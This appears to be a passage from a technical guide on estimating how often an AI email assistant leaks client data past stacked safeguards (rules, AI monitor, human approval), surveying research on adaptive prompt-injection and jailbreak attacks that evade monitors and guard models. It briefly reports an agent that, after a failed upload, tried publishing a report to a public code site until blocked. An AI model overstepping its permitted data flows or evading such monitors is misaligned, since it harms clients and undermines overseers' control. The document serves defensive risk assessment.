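| All 30, with no sign of which ones the monitor escalated | 13.6% | 4 | 2.6% |
| All 30, with the escalated ones marked | 75% of escalated, 5.2% of others | 15.5 | 1.45% |

On these figures, reading every email that passes the rules, instead of only the escalated ones, lowers the leak rate by just 0.05 percentage points, even if the escalated emails are marked. At 33 seconds per email, it also raises the reading time from about nine hours a year (1,000 emails) to about 450 hours (49,000 emails).

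The firm could instead require approval for a few kinds of email even when the monitor allows them. In the second audit example, staff found missed leaks only among the 8,000 allowed emails that quoted a client file. Reviewing those emails would take about 73 hours a year. That would be worth the time only if reviewers refused far more than 5.2% of the leaks among them, so the approval screen would have to show where each quoted passage came from.

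The firm can measure its own refusal rates with the same kind of test leaks it uses for the monitor, as long as it picks ones that the rules and the monitor have let through or escalated. It should insert them rarely, because an employee who sees a test leak every day will be more alert than one who sees a real leak twice a year.

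## Testing the assembled stack against an attacker who adapts

A joint miss rate from a fixed set of leak attempts is an average over that set, so it doesn't bound how often an attacker can succeed by changing each attempt after the last one fails.

In the earlier example, the rules and monitor A together missed 9.0% of 1,000 attempts. An attacker who learns about the unlabelled folder can target only that folder, where monitor A misses 60% of attempts. If the attacker then finds a wording that monitor A allows and keeps using it, the miss rate could approach 100%. With monitor B, only about two attempts in 1,000 get past both the rules and the monitor, but an attacker needs to find only one of them. Yang gives a similar warning about the measured rates for rules and judges, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

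### How much adaptation matters

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 enforced fixed rules outside the model.

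*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference on one small model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. But the adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, chosen for being vulnerable, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

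Testing with a weak attacker or too few tries can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers try to make Google's Gemini 4 Argon take an unrequested action in 100 scenarios, with all defences outside the model switched off. As attackers, three weaker Gemini models failed in every scenario within 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320.

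The attackers succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries at each, so their success rate was 13% per scenario but only about 0.1% per try. They received a score after every try. A stranger who emails the accounting firm gets much less feedback, unless they can build a copy of the firm's stack to practise on.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that a test of stacked safeguards can measure:

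- Co-vulnerability is whether an attacker can reach the same goal past each layer, using a different attempt for each one.
- Co-failure is whether two layers miss the same attempt. The phi formula describes this quantity.
- The assembled residual is how often an attacker gets past the whole stack when attacking it as one system.

Suppose an attacker wants Brandt's turnover. The rules allow an email that sends the figure to a permitted recipient, but the monitor would flag its odd wording. If the attacker instead sends the figure in a harmless-looking email to a forbidden address, the monitor misses it but the rules block it. The layers are co-vulnerable, because each can be beaten separately for the same goal, but they do not co-fail here, because neither email gets past both.

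Neither result measures the leak risk that remains when the layers run together. The attacker may still find an email that passes both layers, and the firm won't know whether such an email exists unless somebody searches for one. Layers that run in sequence can also affect each other, for example when one alters a message before the next one reads it.

### An attack on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for a stack of seven safeguards around a chat model, Vicuna-7B. Two filters checked for improbable text and odd strings of characters. Two probes, small classifiers, read the chat model's internal activity at a middle and an early layer. A refusal prompt encouraged the model to decline harmful requests, and a scrambling step ran several slightly garbled copies of each prompt and used the majority response. The seventh safeguard was a guard model, a language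 model trained to classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe.

The main attack was an automated search for prompts that would get the chat model to answer 100 harmful requests. The search used information about which safeguards were in place to revise its prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran it three times with no safeguards, and it succeeded on 74% of requests. They then ran it three times per setup, against each safeguard alone, four pairs of safeguards, the full stack, and the full stack without the guard model. Each of these runs started from prompts found without safeguards and searched for better versions.

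The table compares the results with a prediction from the separate tests. Under this prediction, the stack fails on a request only if every member failed on that request when attacked alone.

| Stack | Failure rate of strongest member alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both filters | 72.0% | 65% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 72.7% | 67% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73.0% | 67% | 75.7% |
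| Odd-string filter and scrambling | 64.7% | 59% | 65.7% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| All seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member. All six together did better than the strongest one by about 7 percentage points. But their measured miss rate of 57.3% was higher than predicted, even though the prediction already allowed for the same requests defeating several safeguards. Multiplying the six separate miss rates, which ignores that overlap, gives about 14%, a quarter of the measured rate.

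The full stack failed on only 2.3% of requests. Almost all of that protection came from the guard model, which failed on 3.0% by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. It got past the guard model 19.3% of the time, with about 24 tries per request instead of the first attack's 720. The 2.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the full stack would do against other attackers.

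The stack also refused more harmless requests than its safeguards' individual results predicted. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused those 60 and 23 more. The refusal prompt and the scrambling step both change how the chat model responds, and in combination with the other safeguards they caused the extra refusals. The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another benchmark.

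### Chance, difficulty and grading errors

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attribute the stack's unexpectedly high failure rate to interactions between members, but chance could explain much of it. The attack is partly random, so two runs don't succeed on exactly the same requests even without a safeguard. Phi averaged 0.62 across three such runs. With a success rate of 74%, that means two runs both succeed on about 67% of requests.

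Even a stack of two safeguards that do nothing would show a gap between predicted and measured attack success. The prediction would count only requests on which both separate attacks succeeded, which would be 67% if those attacks agreed only as much as the runs without safeguards did. A single attack on the stack would succeed on 74%. This difference of 7 percentage points is close to the differences for the four pairs, which range from 6.7 to 8.7, so variation between attack runs could explain them. The two filters fit this explanation well, since they blocked almost none of the attack's prompts. The extra false refusals are better evidence of interaction, because no search was involved and the gap was identical in all three replicates.

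The runs without safeguards also help interpret co-vulnerability. For the 15 pairs that leave out the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and no pair was clearly above the 0.62 that the attack produced with no safeguard present. These high values partly reflect that some requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than weaknesses the safeguards share. After an adjustment for how often the undefended model answered each request, the average phi for these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

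Three runs may be too few for this comparison. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three values of phi between runs without safeguards were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the value of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, so the result seemed clear. It was no longer clear once the third run added the two lower values.

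Measuring co-failure also requires a comparison without safeguards. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, neither the improbable-text filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any. The pair therefore had a phi of 1, which would normally mean that they share every blind spot. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but prevented very few successful attacks, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

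Grading which attacks succeeded can also introduce errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the grader. Its verdict on success changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same response twice, so they took the majority of five verdicts. The model also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successful attacks. If they had treated the 240 as failed attacks, they would have underestimated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

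One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had detected only 69% of the attacks the researcher judged successful, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

A grader can also miss the same leaks as the safeguard it is testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks on systems that checked each response for text from their confidential instructions. But the grader also looked for exact text, so both the check and the grader would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The firm would have the same problem if its grader relied on the same labels as its rules.

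### What fixed rules change for an attacker

The failure rates in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study don't apply to the accounting firm. Both chat models are small and date from 2023, the attacks were jailbreaks rather than attempts to extract private data, and none of the seven safeguards tracked where data came from or where it was going. An attacker who might persuade a model with a better argument can't use one to put an address on a reader list.

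Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested fixed rules on agents built from two small open-weight models. Each agent did 13 tasks while reading planted instructions. The strictest rules allowed only actions that the user's task required. The larger model tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 84% of 156 runs, and these rules let 7.7% of the attacks through. The corresponding figures for the smaller model were 64% and 1.3%.

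All the attacks that succeeded against these rules came from a single task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker wanted it to contain a false statement. Each task was run 12 times, so a 7.7% success rate over 156 runs means that the attack on the larger model worked every time on that task and never on the other 12 tasks. This split explains why persistence didn't help. The researchers calculated that ten tries against the strictest rules would succeed no more often than one, while ten tries against a mere warning in the prompt would raise the attack's success rate on the larger model from 77% to 85%.

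Fixed rules can still have holes that a fixed test doesn't find. Aljumaily and colleagues compared simple and more careful checks on the details of a tool call. The planted attacks succeeded almost equally often against both, at 21% and 22% with the larger model. But when the researchers tried 33 variants of forbidden calls, the simple checks let through 18, the more careful checks 6, and the strictest rules 1.

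Few researchers have tested fixed rules against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls but lets a language model update the limits during a task. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to fool the model that updates the limits succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because its milder wording was less effective on the agent. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, used one small model and didn't test attacks that stay within the agent's authorised actions.

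*guardscope* (2026) goes too far in calling this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier adaptive tests by Progent's developers, and Sistla and colleagues later ran an attacking agent against Tether. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its rules blocked 23 of 24 prohibited variants written by someone who knew the system. The one they missed spread its steps over several sessions, and the system tracks combinations of actions only within a session.

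A tester can also assume that the model obeys every planted instruction, instead of searching for wording that persuades it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) did this by giving an agent's submodels the attacker's text in place of their own task. Turning the agent's policies on raised the number of injections it resisted from 425 to 735, but reduced the number of tasks it completed from 523 to 351. This kind of test shows what the rules permit in the worst case, but only for the attacks tested.

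An informed attacker will therefore use flows that the rules allow. If every attempt at the accounting firm uses an allowed flow, the rules' miss rate rises from 20% to 100%. Monitor A would then be the only automatic safeguard left, and it misses nearly half of such attempts even before the attacker improves the wording.

The rules still limit what the attacker can get. A stranger gains nothing from an email that goes to Brandt's finance manager. To receive any data, the stranger needs an exception, missing labels, a flaw in the enforcement or the cooperation of a permitted reader. The firm can focus its adaptive tests on these cases. A second flow-control system may not help with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) notes that four such systems struggle with the same few cases, including one in which the user tells the agent to pay whatever a document specifies and an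 attacker wrote the document.

The firm can also design its exceptions so that attackers gain nothing by adapting. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) defines this property, robust declassification. It holds if an attacker who interferes with the system can do no more than one who only watches what it releases. For example, if the assistant publishes the same list of free hours to everyone, no enquiry reveals more, however it is worded. The wording may greatly affect how much a reply reveals if the assistant instead picks calendar entries to quote for each enquiry. Robust declassification doesn't make an exception safe, because the published list could itself contain a secret.

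### Do extra layers do more harm than good?

Some security engineers prefer one strong safeguard to several weak ones, because each extra layer makes the system harder to understand and may encourage its operators to take more risks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support part of this objection. Five of the seven safeguards barely changed the main attack's success rate. The stack of six had a failure rate 7 percentage points lower than that of its best member alone, but it refused 82% of harmless requests.

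Layers can also break each other. When *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defences around an agent's memory, one defence lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The crash revealed the problem, but the paper warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

Deep and colleagues found that weak defences can work better in combination, even against a persistent attacker. Each defence that relied on the model's own judgment eventually leaked secrets when used alone. A combination of these defences and an input filter leaked in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, and those leaks were minor fragments, although the grader would have missed any encoded secrets.

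The risk from complexity depends largely on what a layer can do. If a layer can only stop a message or send it to a person, adding it can't turn a blocked message into a leak, provided the other layers and the people involved behave as before. A layer that changes messages can cause a leak. For example, if the firm removed client names before the monitor read an email, the monitor might no longer detect that a note was about the client receiving it. The firm should either avoid such steps or place them after the monitor and have the rules check the final message again.

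The firm can test whether a layer adds protection by attacking the stack with and without it, giving the attacker the same budget each time. If the results are the same, the layer may not be worth its false alarms. But the firm should try several kinds of attack before removing it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the filter for improbable text blocked none of the prompts from the main attack but every prompt from an older, cruder one.

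## A worked estimate for one agent

Suppose the accounting firm runs monitor A behind its data-flow rules and has an employee approve every outgoing email. The firm wants to know how likely the assistant is to leak client data in the coming year. The employee's refusal rate comes from Anthropic's tests, but every other input below is invented or derived from an invented one.

| Input | Value | Origin |
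| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of leak attempts | 80% forbidden flows, 15% approved channels, 5% unlabelled data | Invented |
| Rules' miss rate on approved channels and unlabelled data | 100% | Follows from the definitions |
| Monitor's miss rate on approved channels | 40% | Invented |
| Monitor's miss rate on unlabelled data | 60% | Invented |
| Share of forbidden flows that pass both the rules and the monitor | At most 0.15% | Calculated from three invented numbers |
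| Share of the remaining leaks that the employee refuses | 5% | Measured on dangerous commands, not emails |
| Leak attempts per year | 10 | Invented |

To keep the tree small, the monitor only blocks or allows and never escalates.

### The event tree

An event tree applies the chain rule to each kind of attempt, one safeguard at a time. The table shows where 1,000 attempts end up.

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Rules or monitor stop | Reach the employee | Employee refuses | Leak |
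| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden flow | 800 | 798.8 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Approved channel | 150 | 90 | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Unlabelled data | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 908.8 | 91.2 | 4.56 | 86.64 |

The approved channels and the unlabelled data give the two-layer result of 9.0%. Forbidden flows that get past flawed enforcement add 0.8 × 0.15% = 0.12%, for a total of 9.12%. The employee lets 95% of these leaks through, so the residual leak probability is 9.12% × 0.95 = 8.66% per attempt. Because the 0.15% is an upper bound, the total is slightly pessimistic, but forbidden flows account for only about 1% of the leaks.

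Multiplying the three separate miss rates gives a very different answer:

0.20 × 0.098 × 0.864 = 1.69%

That is about a fifth of the tree's figure. Nearly all of the gap comes from the monitor, which misses 9.8% of all attempts but 45% of those that the rules let through. This makes the product too low by a factor of 4.6. Using the employee's general miss rate of 86.4% instead of 95% lowers it by only another factor of 1.1.

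### From one attempt to a year

With ten attempts a year, the firm should expect 10 × 8.66% = 0.87 leaks. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.0866)¹⁰, or about 60%. The plain product would give 0.17 expected leaks and a chance of about 16%. A partner might accept the risk at 16% but probably not at 60%.

Attempts often aren't independent, because many of them may try the same gap. Lohn notes that large automated attacks on a single target, such as those by worms, typically all fail or all succeed. The next table shows the results if the ten attempts are copies of fewer distinct messages and the stack treats every copy of a message the same way.

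| Different messages | Copies of each | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak | Average leaks in a year that has any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.87 | 36% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.87 | 17% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.87 | 9% | 10 |

The expected number of leaks stays the same, but they cluster. With ten copies of one message, the firm has a 91% chance of no leaks in the year and a 9% chance of ten. In practice the monitor and the employee may not treat identical messages the same way, which gives each copy a separate chance of leaking and moves the result back towards the first row.

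There is good evidence that attackers reuse their material. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that 54 templates covered 95% of the injections they collected from the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Test attacks are repetitive too. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study in which automated tools produced thousands of working attacks, many of them probably rewordings of a few tricks.

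The expected number of leaks rises if attackers learn from the results. Suppose one attacker makes all ten attempts, trying a new message each time until one works and then reusing it. The chance of at least one leak is still 60%, but attempt k now leaks if any of the first k messages would have worked, which has probability 1 − 0.9134ᵏ. Summing over the ten attempts gives 3.7 expected leaks instead of 0.87.

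An attacker who learns about each layer separately would do better still. In Lohn's model of such an attacker, a defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it. Getting past two defences that each fail 2% of the time then takes about 98 attempts, compared with about 2,500 for an attacker who must beat both at once by luck. But the attacker would have to know which defence stopped each attempt, and a stranger emailing the firm usually can't tell.

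Failed attempts also give the firm a chance to react. If it notices one failure in five and shuts the attacker out, the chance of a leak before the shutout is 0.0866 ÷ (0.0866 + 0.9134 × 0.2), or 32%, even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying forever. Without detection, an attacker who keeps varying the message eventually succeeds.

### How many attempts to expect

The figure of ten attempts a year is the weakest input. Published studies mostly count planted instructions, and a planted instruction becomes a leak attempt only when an agent acts on it.

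In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for known injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each hit, and had people check the results. Many hits were harmless, including research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude, including one that was a website author's experiment. However, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, and Google gives no rate per agent.

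Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive for almost 4,000 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. An agent that read 100,000 pages a year would encounter about one page with an injection, if it read the same mix of pages as the archive contains. With two further sources, the team collected 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted the agent's own instructions. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to detect AI crawlers or keep them from reusing content. A search for known phrases misses attacks with new wording, so the true numbers are higher by an unknown amount.

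How often an agent acts on planted text varies widely. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages, the models followed planted instructions in at most 8% of trials. Testers commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, some aimed at data and others at fraud or phishing. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the lower rate, 1,000 planted emails would produce about one successful hijack, compared with about 190 at the higher rate. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Anthropic model, so the comparison between companies may not carry over to other attacks.

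Web figures are also a poor guide to email, because an attacker can write to the firm directly instead of waiting for its assistant to visit a page. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. Barracuda, which found them, didn't say how common they were. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, an engineer at Sublime Security gives one of the few email counts, a few dozen unique cases in a week. Those emails hid harmless text to get past AI spam filters and didn't try to extract anything.

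Detector alerts alone can't fill the gap. Microsoft (2026) recorded a surge of about three months in hits on a signature for invisible characters, which researchers associate with prompt injection. The surge came from a phishing campaign that used the characters to break up words like "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them.

The firm can get better numbers from its own records. Microsoft's email protection now has a separate detection label for prompt injection, so the firm could count the planted emails the detector recognises. The detector quarantines the ones it is confident about before an AI system can process them, so the assistant mostly receives those the detector missed. A year without a known attack attempt is weak evidence of safety. Even if the firm would have noticed every attempt, seeing none in a year is compatible with an average of up to three attempts a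 year, at 95% confidence.

Accidental attempts are easier to count. The rules log each email they refuse, and a random audit of the emails they allow gives an estimate of the attempts they missed. In one accidental attempt at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. Last year's accidents are a reasonable guide to next year's if the assistant and its tasks stay the same. In the quiet year described at the start, the assistant made 50 leak attempts. If each had an 8.66% chance of succeeding, the firm would expect 4.3 leaks and could be almost certain of at least one.

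### How the size of the loss enters

A leak rate counts all leaks equally, but some can cost far more than others. The expected yearly loss from each kind of attempt is the total number of attempts per year multiplied by that kind's share of attempts, its leak rate and its average cost per leak. The agent's total expected yearly loss is the sum of these losses.

Suppose a leak through an approved channel costs the firm $10,000, because it usually reaches someone who already deals with the firm. A leak of unlabelled data costs $50,000, because it can go to anyone, and a forbidden flow that gets through costs $100,000. All three figures are invented. With ten attempts, the expected losses are:

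- Approved channels: 0.57 leaks × $10,000 = $5,700
- Unlabelled data: 0.285 leaks × $50,000 = $14,250
- Forbidden flows: 0.0114 leaks × $100,000 = $1,140

The total is about $21,100 a year. Unlabelled data accounts for a third of the leaks but two-thirds of the loss.

A firm that can't put a price on a leak could start with a severity scale. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a fully reversible action that stays in the local workspace, to 10, for company-wide and irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. The firm can use such a scale to sort leaks, but it shouldn't average the scores as if a 10 were twice as bad as a 5.

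Clustering also affects the loss. Ten emails that tell Brandt's finance manager about the same note do little more damage than one. If the emails instead use the same gap to expose ten clients, they may do more than ten times the damage of one, because the firm could lose its reputation as well as the clients.

### How uncertain the answer is

The monitor's conditional recall comes from a hypothetical test in which the monitor caught 110 of 200 attempts, with a 95% interval of 47.8% to 62.0%. Using that interval in the tree gives a leak probability of 7.3% to 10.0% per attempt and a 53% to 65% chance of at least one leak in ten attempts.

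This narrow range covers only the sampling error in one test and assumes that the mix of attempts is known. The next table varies the mix and keeps all the other inputs fixed.

| Forbidden / approved / unlabelled | Leak probability per attempt | Chance of at least one leak in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 8.7% | 60% |
| 50% / 37.5% / 12.5% | 21.4% | 91% |
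| 0% / 0% / 100% | 57% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row gives the result for an attacker who has found the unlabelled folder and uses only that. Even this figure is imprecise, because the monitor's miss rate on unlabelled data comes from 50 attempts. The interval for that rate alone puts the result between 43% and 70%.

If the firm is unsure which mix it faces, it should calculate the yearly chance for each mix and average the results. If it considers the first and third rows equally likely, the average of 20% and 91% is about 56%. Averaging the leak probabilities first and then calculating the yearly chance would give 72%. The unknown mix is the same for all ten attempts, so it makes leaks cluster, as copied messages do.

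A firm that has never tested its safeguards together knows only their three separate miss rates, which are consistent with any joint miss rate from 0 to 9.8%. If it can't run a joint test, it could report 9.8% as its worst case for the assumed mix. In this example, that figure is close to the tree's 8.66% and nearly six times the product of the three separate rates.

### Which input matters most

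The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the expected number of leaks per year, which is 0.87 with the original inputs.

| Input | Range | Origin of the range | Expected leaks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 1 to 100 | Invented | 0.09 to 8.7 |
| Mix of attempts | First to last row of the previous table | Invented | 0.22 to 5.7 |
| Monitor's miss rate on passed attempts | 38.0% to 52.2% | Sampling error | 0.73 to 1.00 |
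| Share the employee refuses | 11% to 2% | Sampling error | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Leak rate for forbidden flows | 0% to 1.1% | From perfect enforcement to a known flaw | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The number of attempts and their mix affect the estimate far more than the other inputs do, and testing the safeguards doesn't measure either one. The leak probability per attempt doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so the mix affects it most.

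The monitor's range is narrow only because the firm has tested the monitor on passed traffic. If the firm had instead taken a miss rate from auto mode's published results, it could have picked anything from 5.7% to about 70%, and the tree would have given between 0.12 and 1.3 expected leaks.

### Comparing three improvements

The firm has money for one improvement and is considering three:

- It could close an approved channel, for example by no longer letting clients' labels cover partners' notes. Suppose 100 of the 150 approved-channel attempts use that channel. They then become forbidden flows.
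- It could improve the monitor on passed traffic, so that it misses 20% of approved-channel attempts and 30% of those with unlabelled data, half as many as before.
- It could build a better approval screen that raises the employee's refusal rate from 5% to 30%.

The size of each improvement is invented. The last two columns again assume ten attempts a year.

| Change | Leak probability per attempt | Chance of at least one leak | Expected loss |
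| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.7% | 60% | $21,100 |
| Close one approved channel | 4.9% | 39% | $17,400 |
| Better monitor on passed traffic | 4.4% | 36% | $11,100 |
| Better approval screen | 6.4% | 48% | $15,500 |
| All three | 1.8% | 17% | $6,900 |

The better monitor is the best change on every measure. Closing the channel prevents almost as many leaks but saves the least money, because the leaks it prevents cost little. All three changes together lower the leak probability to about the value the plain product gave before the firm changed anything.

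How much a better monitor reduces the leak risk depends on which attempts it gets better at catching. If the firm instead halved the monitor's miss rate on forbidden flows, from 1% to 0.5%, the leak probability would fall only from 8.66% to 8.65%.

Closing a channel could even raise the risk from an attacker who adapts. If all 100 attempts moved to the unlabelled folder, where the monitor is weakest, the leak probability would rise to 10.6%. Labelling the folder is safer against such an attacker, because the leak probability would fall to 7.7% even if all 50 attempts that use the folder moved to approved channels. Accidental leaks don't move in this way, so closing a channel looks better for a firm that worries mainly about the assistant's own mistakes.

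The new approval screen is the hardest change to judge. It would have to raise the refusal rate to about 52% to match the better monitor. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, the best screen cut approvals of malicious requests from 55% to 24%. If the firm's employee improved in the same proportion, the leak probability would be 3.8%, lower than with either other change. But the employee would see a leak perhaps once a year among tens of thousands of emails, so the firm should test a new screen with seeded leaks before relying on it.

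### What a report of the estimate should state

A bare "8.7%" would be nearly useless to anyone outside the firm, and to the firm itself a year later. A report should include at least the following:

- The unit, the definition of a leak and the assumed mix of attempts. The report should give the leak probability for each kind of attempt, so that readers can apply a different mix.
- The attacker. The report should say whether the attempts came from accidents, a fixed test set or someone who adapted to the stack, and how many tries and how much feedback that person had. The accounting firm would have to state, as Yang does, that no attacker adapted to its safeguards.
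- The origin of each number. Measured rates need their raw counts and intervals, and borrowed or invented ones need a label. If the firm has no joint data, it should give the bounds instead of a product.
- The scoring of escalations. Unless the firm has measured what its reviewers do with escalated emails, it should give the results both ways.
- The versions of the rules, the monitor's model and prompt, and the approval screen. The firm should log the model that actually answered each call. When Yang requested a DeepSeek model under the name "deepseek-chat", the service used one called "deepseek-v4-flash" for all 1,638 calls.
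- The test conditions. Yang had three judges decide about 100 cases a second time, one by one instead of in batches of ten, and between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed. A monitor that handles emails singly in live use needs a test that does the same.
- The false-alarm rate for the same versions and settings.
- The yearly figure, with the number of attempts behind it and the assumption about whether they reuse the same gap.
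- An expiry condition.

Estimates like this can go out of date quickly. The tests that Anthropic commissioned used the versions of two coding tools available on July 17, 2026. When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, it noted that OpenAI had just released a new version of its reviewer that could change them. The accounting firm could state that its estimate expires after six months, or sooner if the monitor's model changes, someone adds a tool or an exception to the rules, or an audit finds that more than 30% of leak attempts get past the rules.
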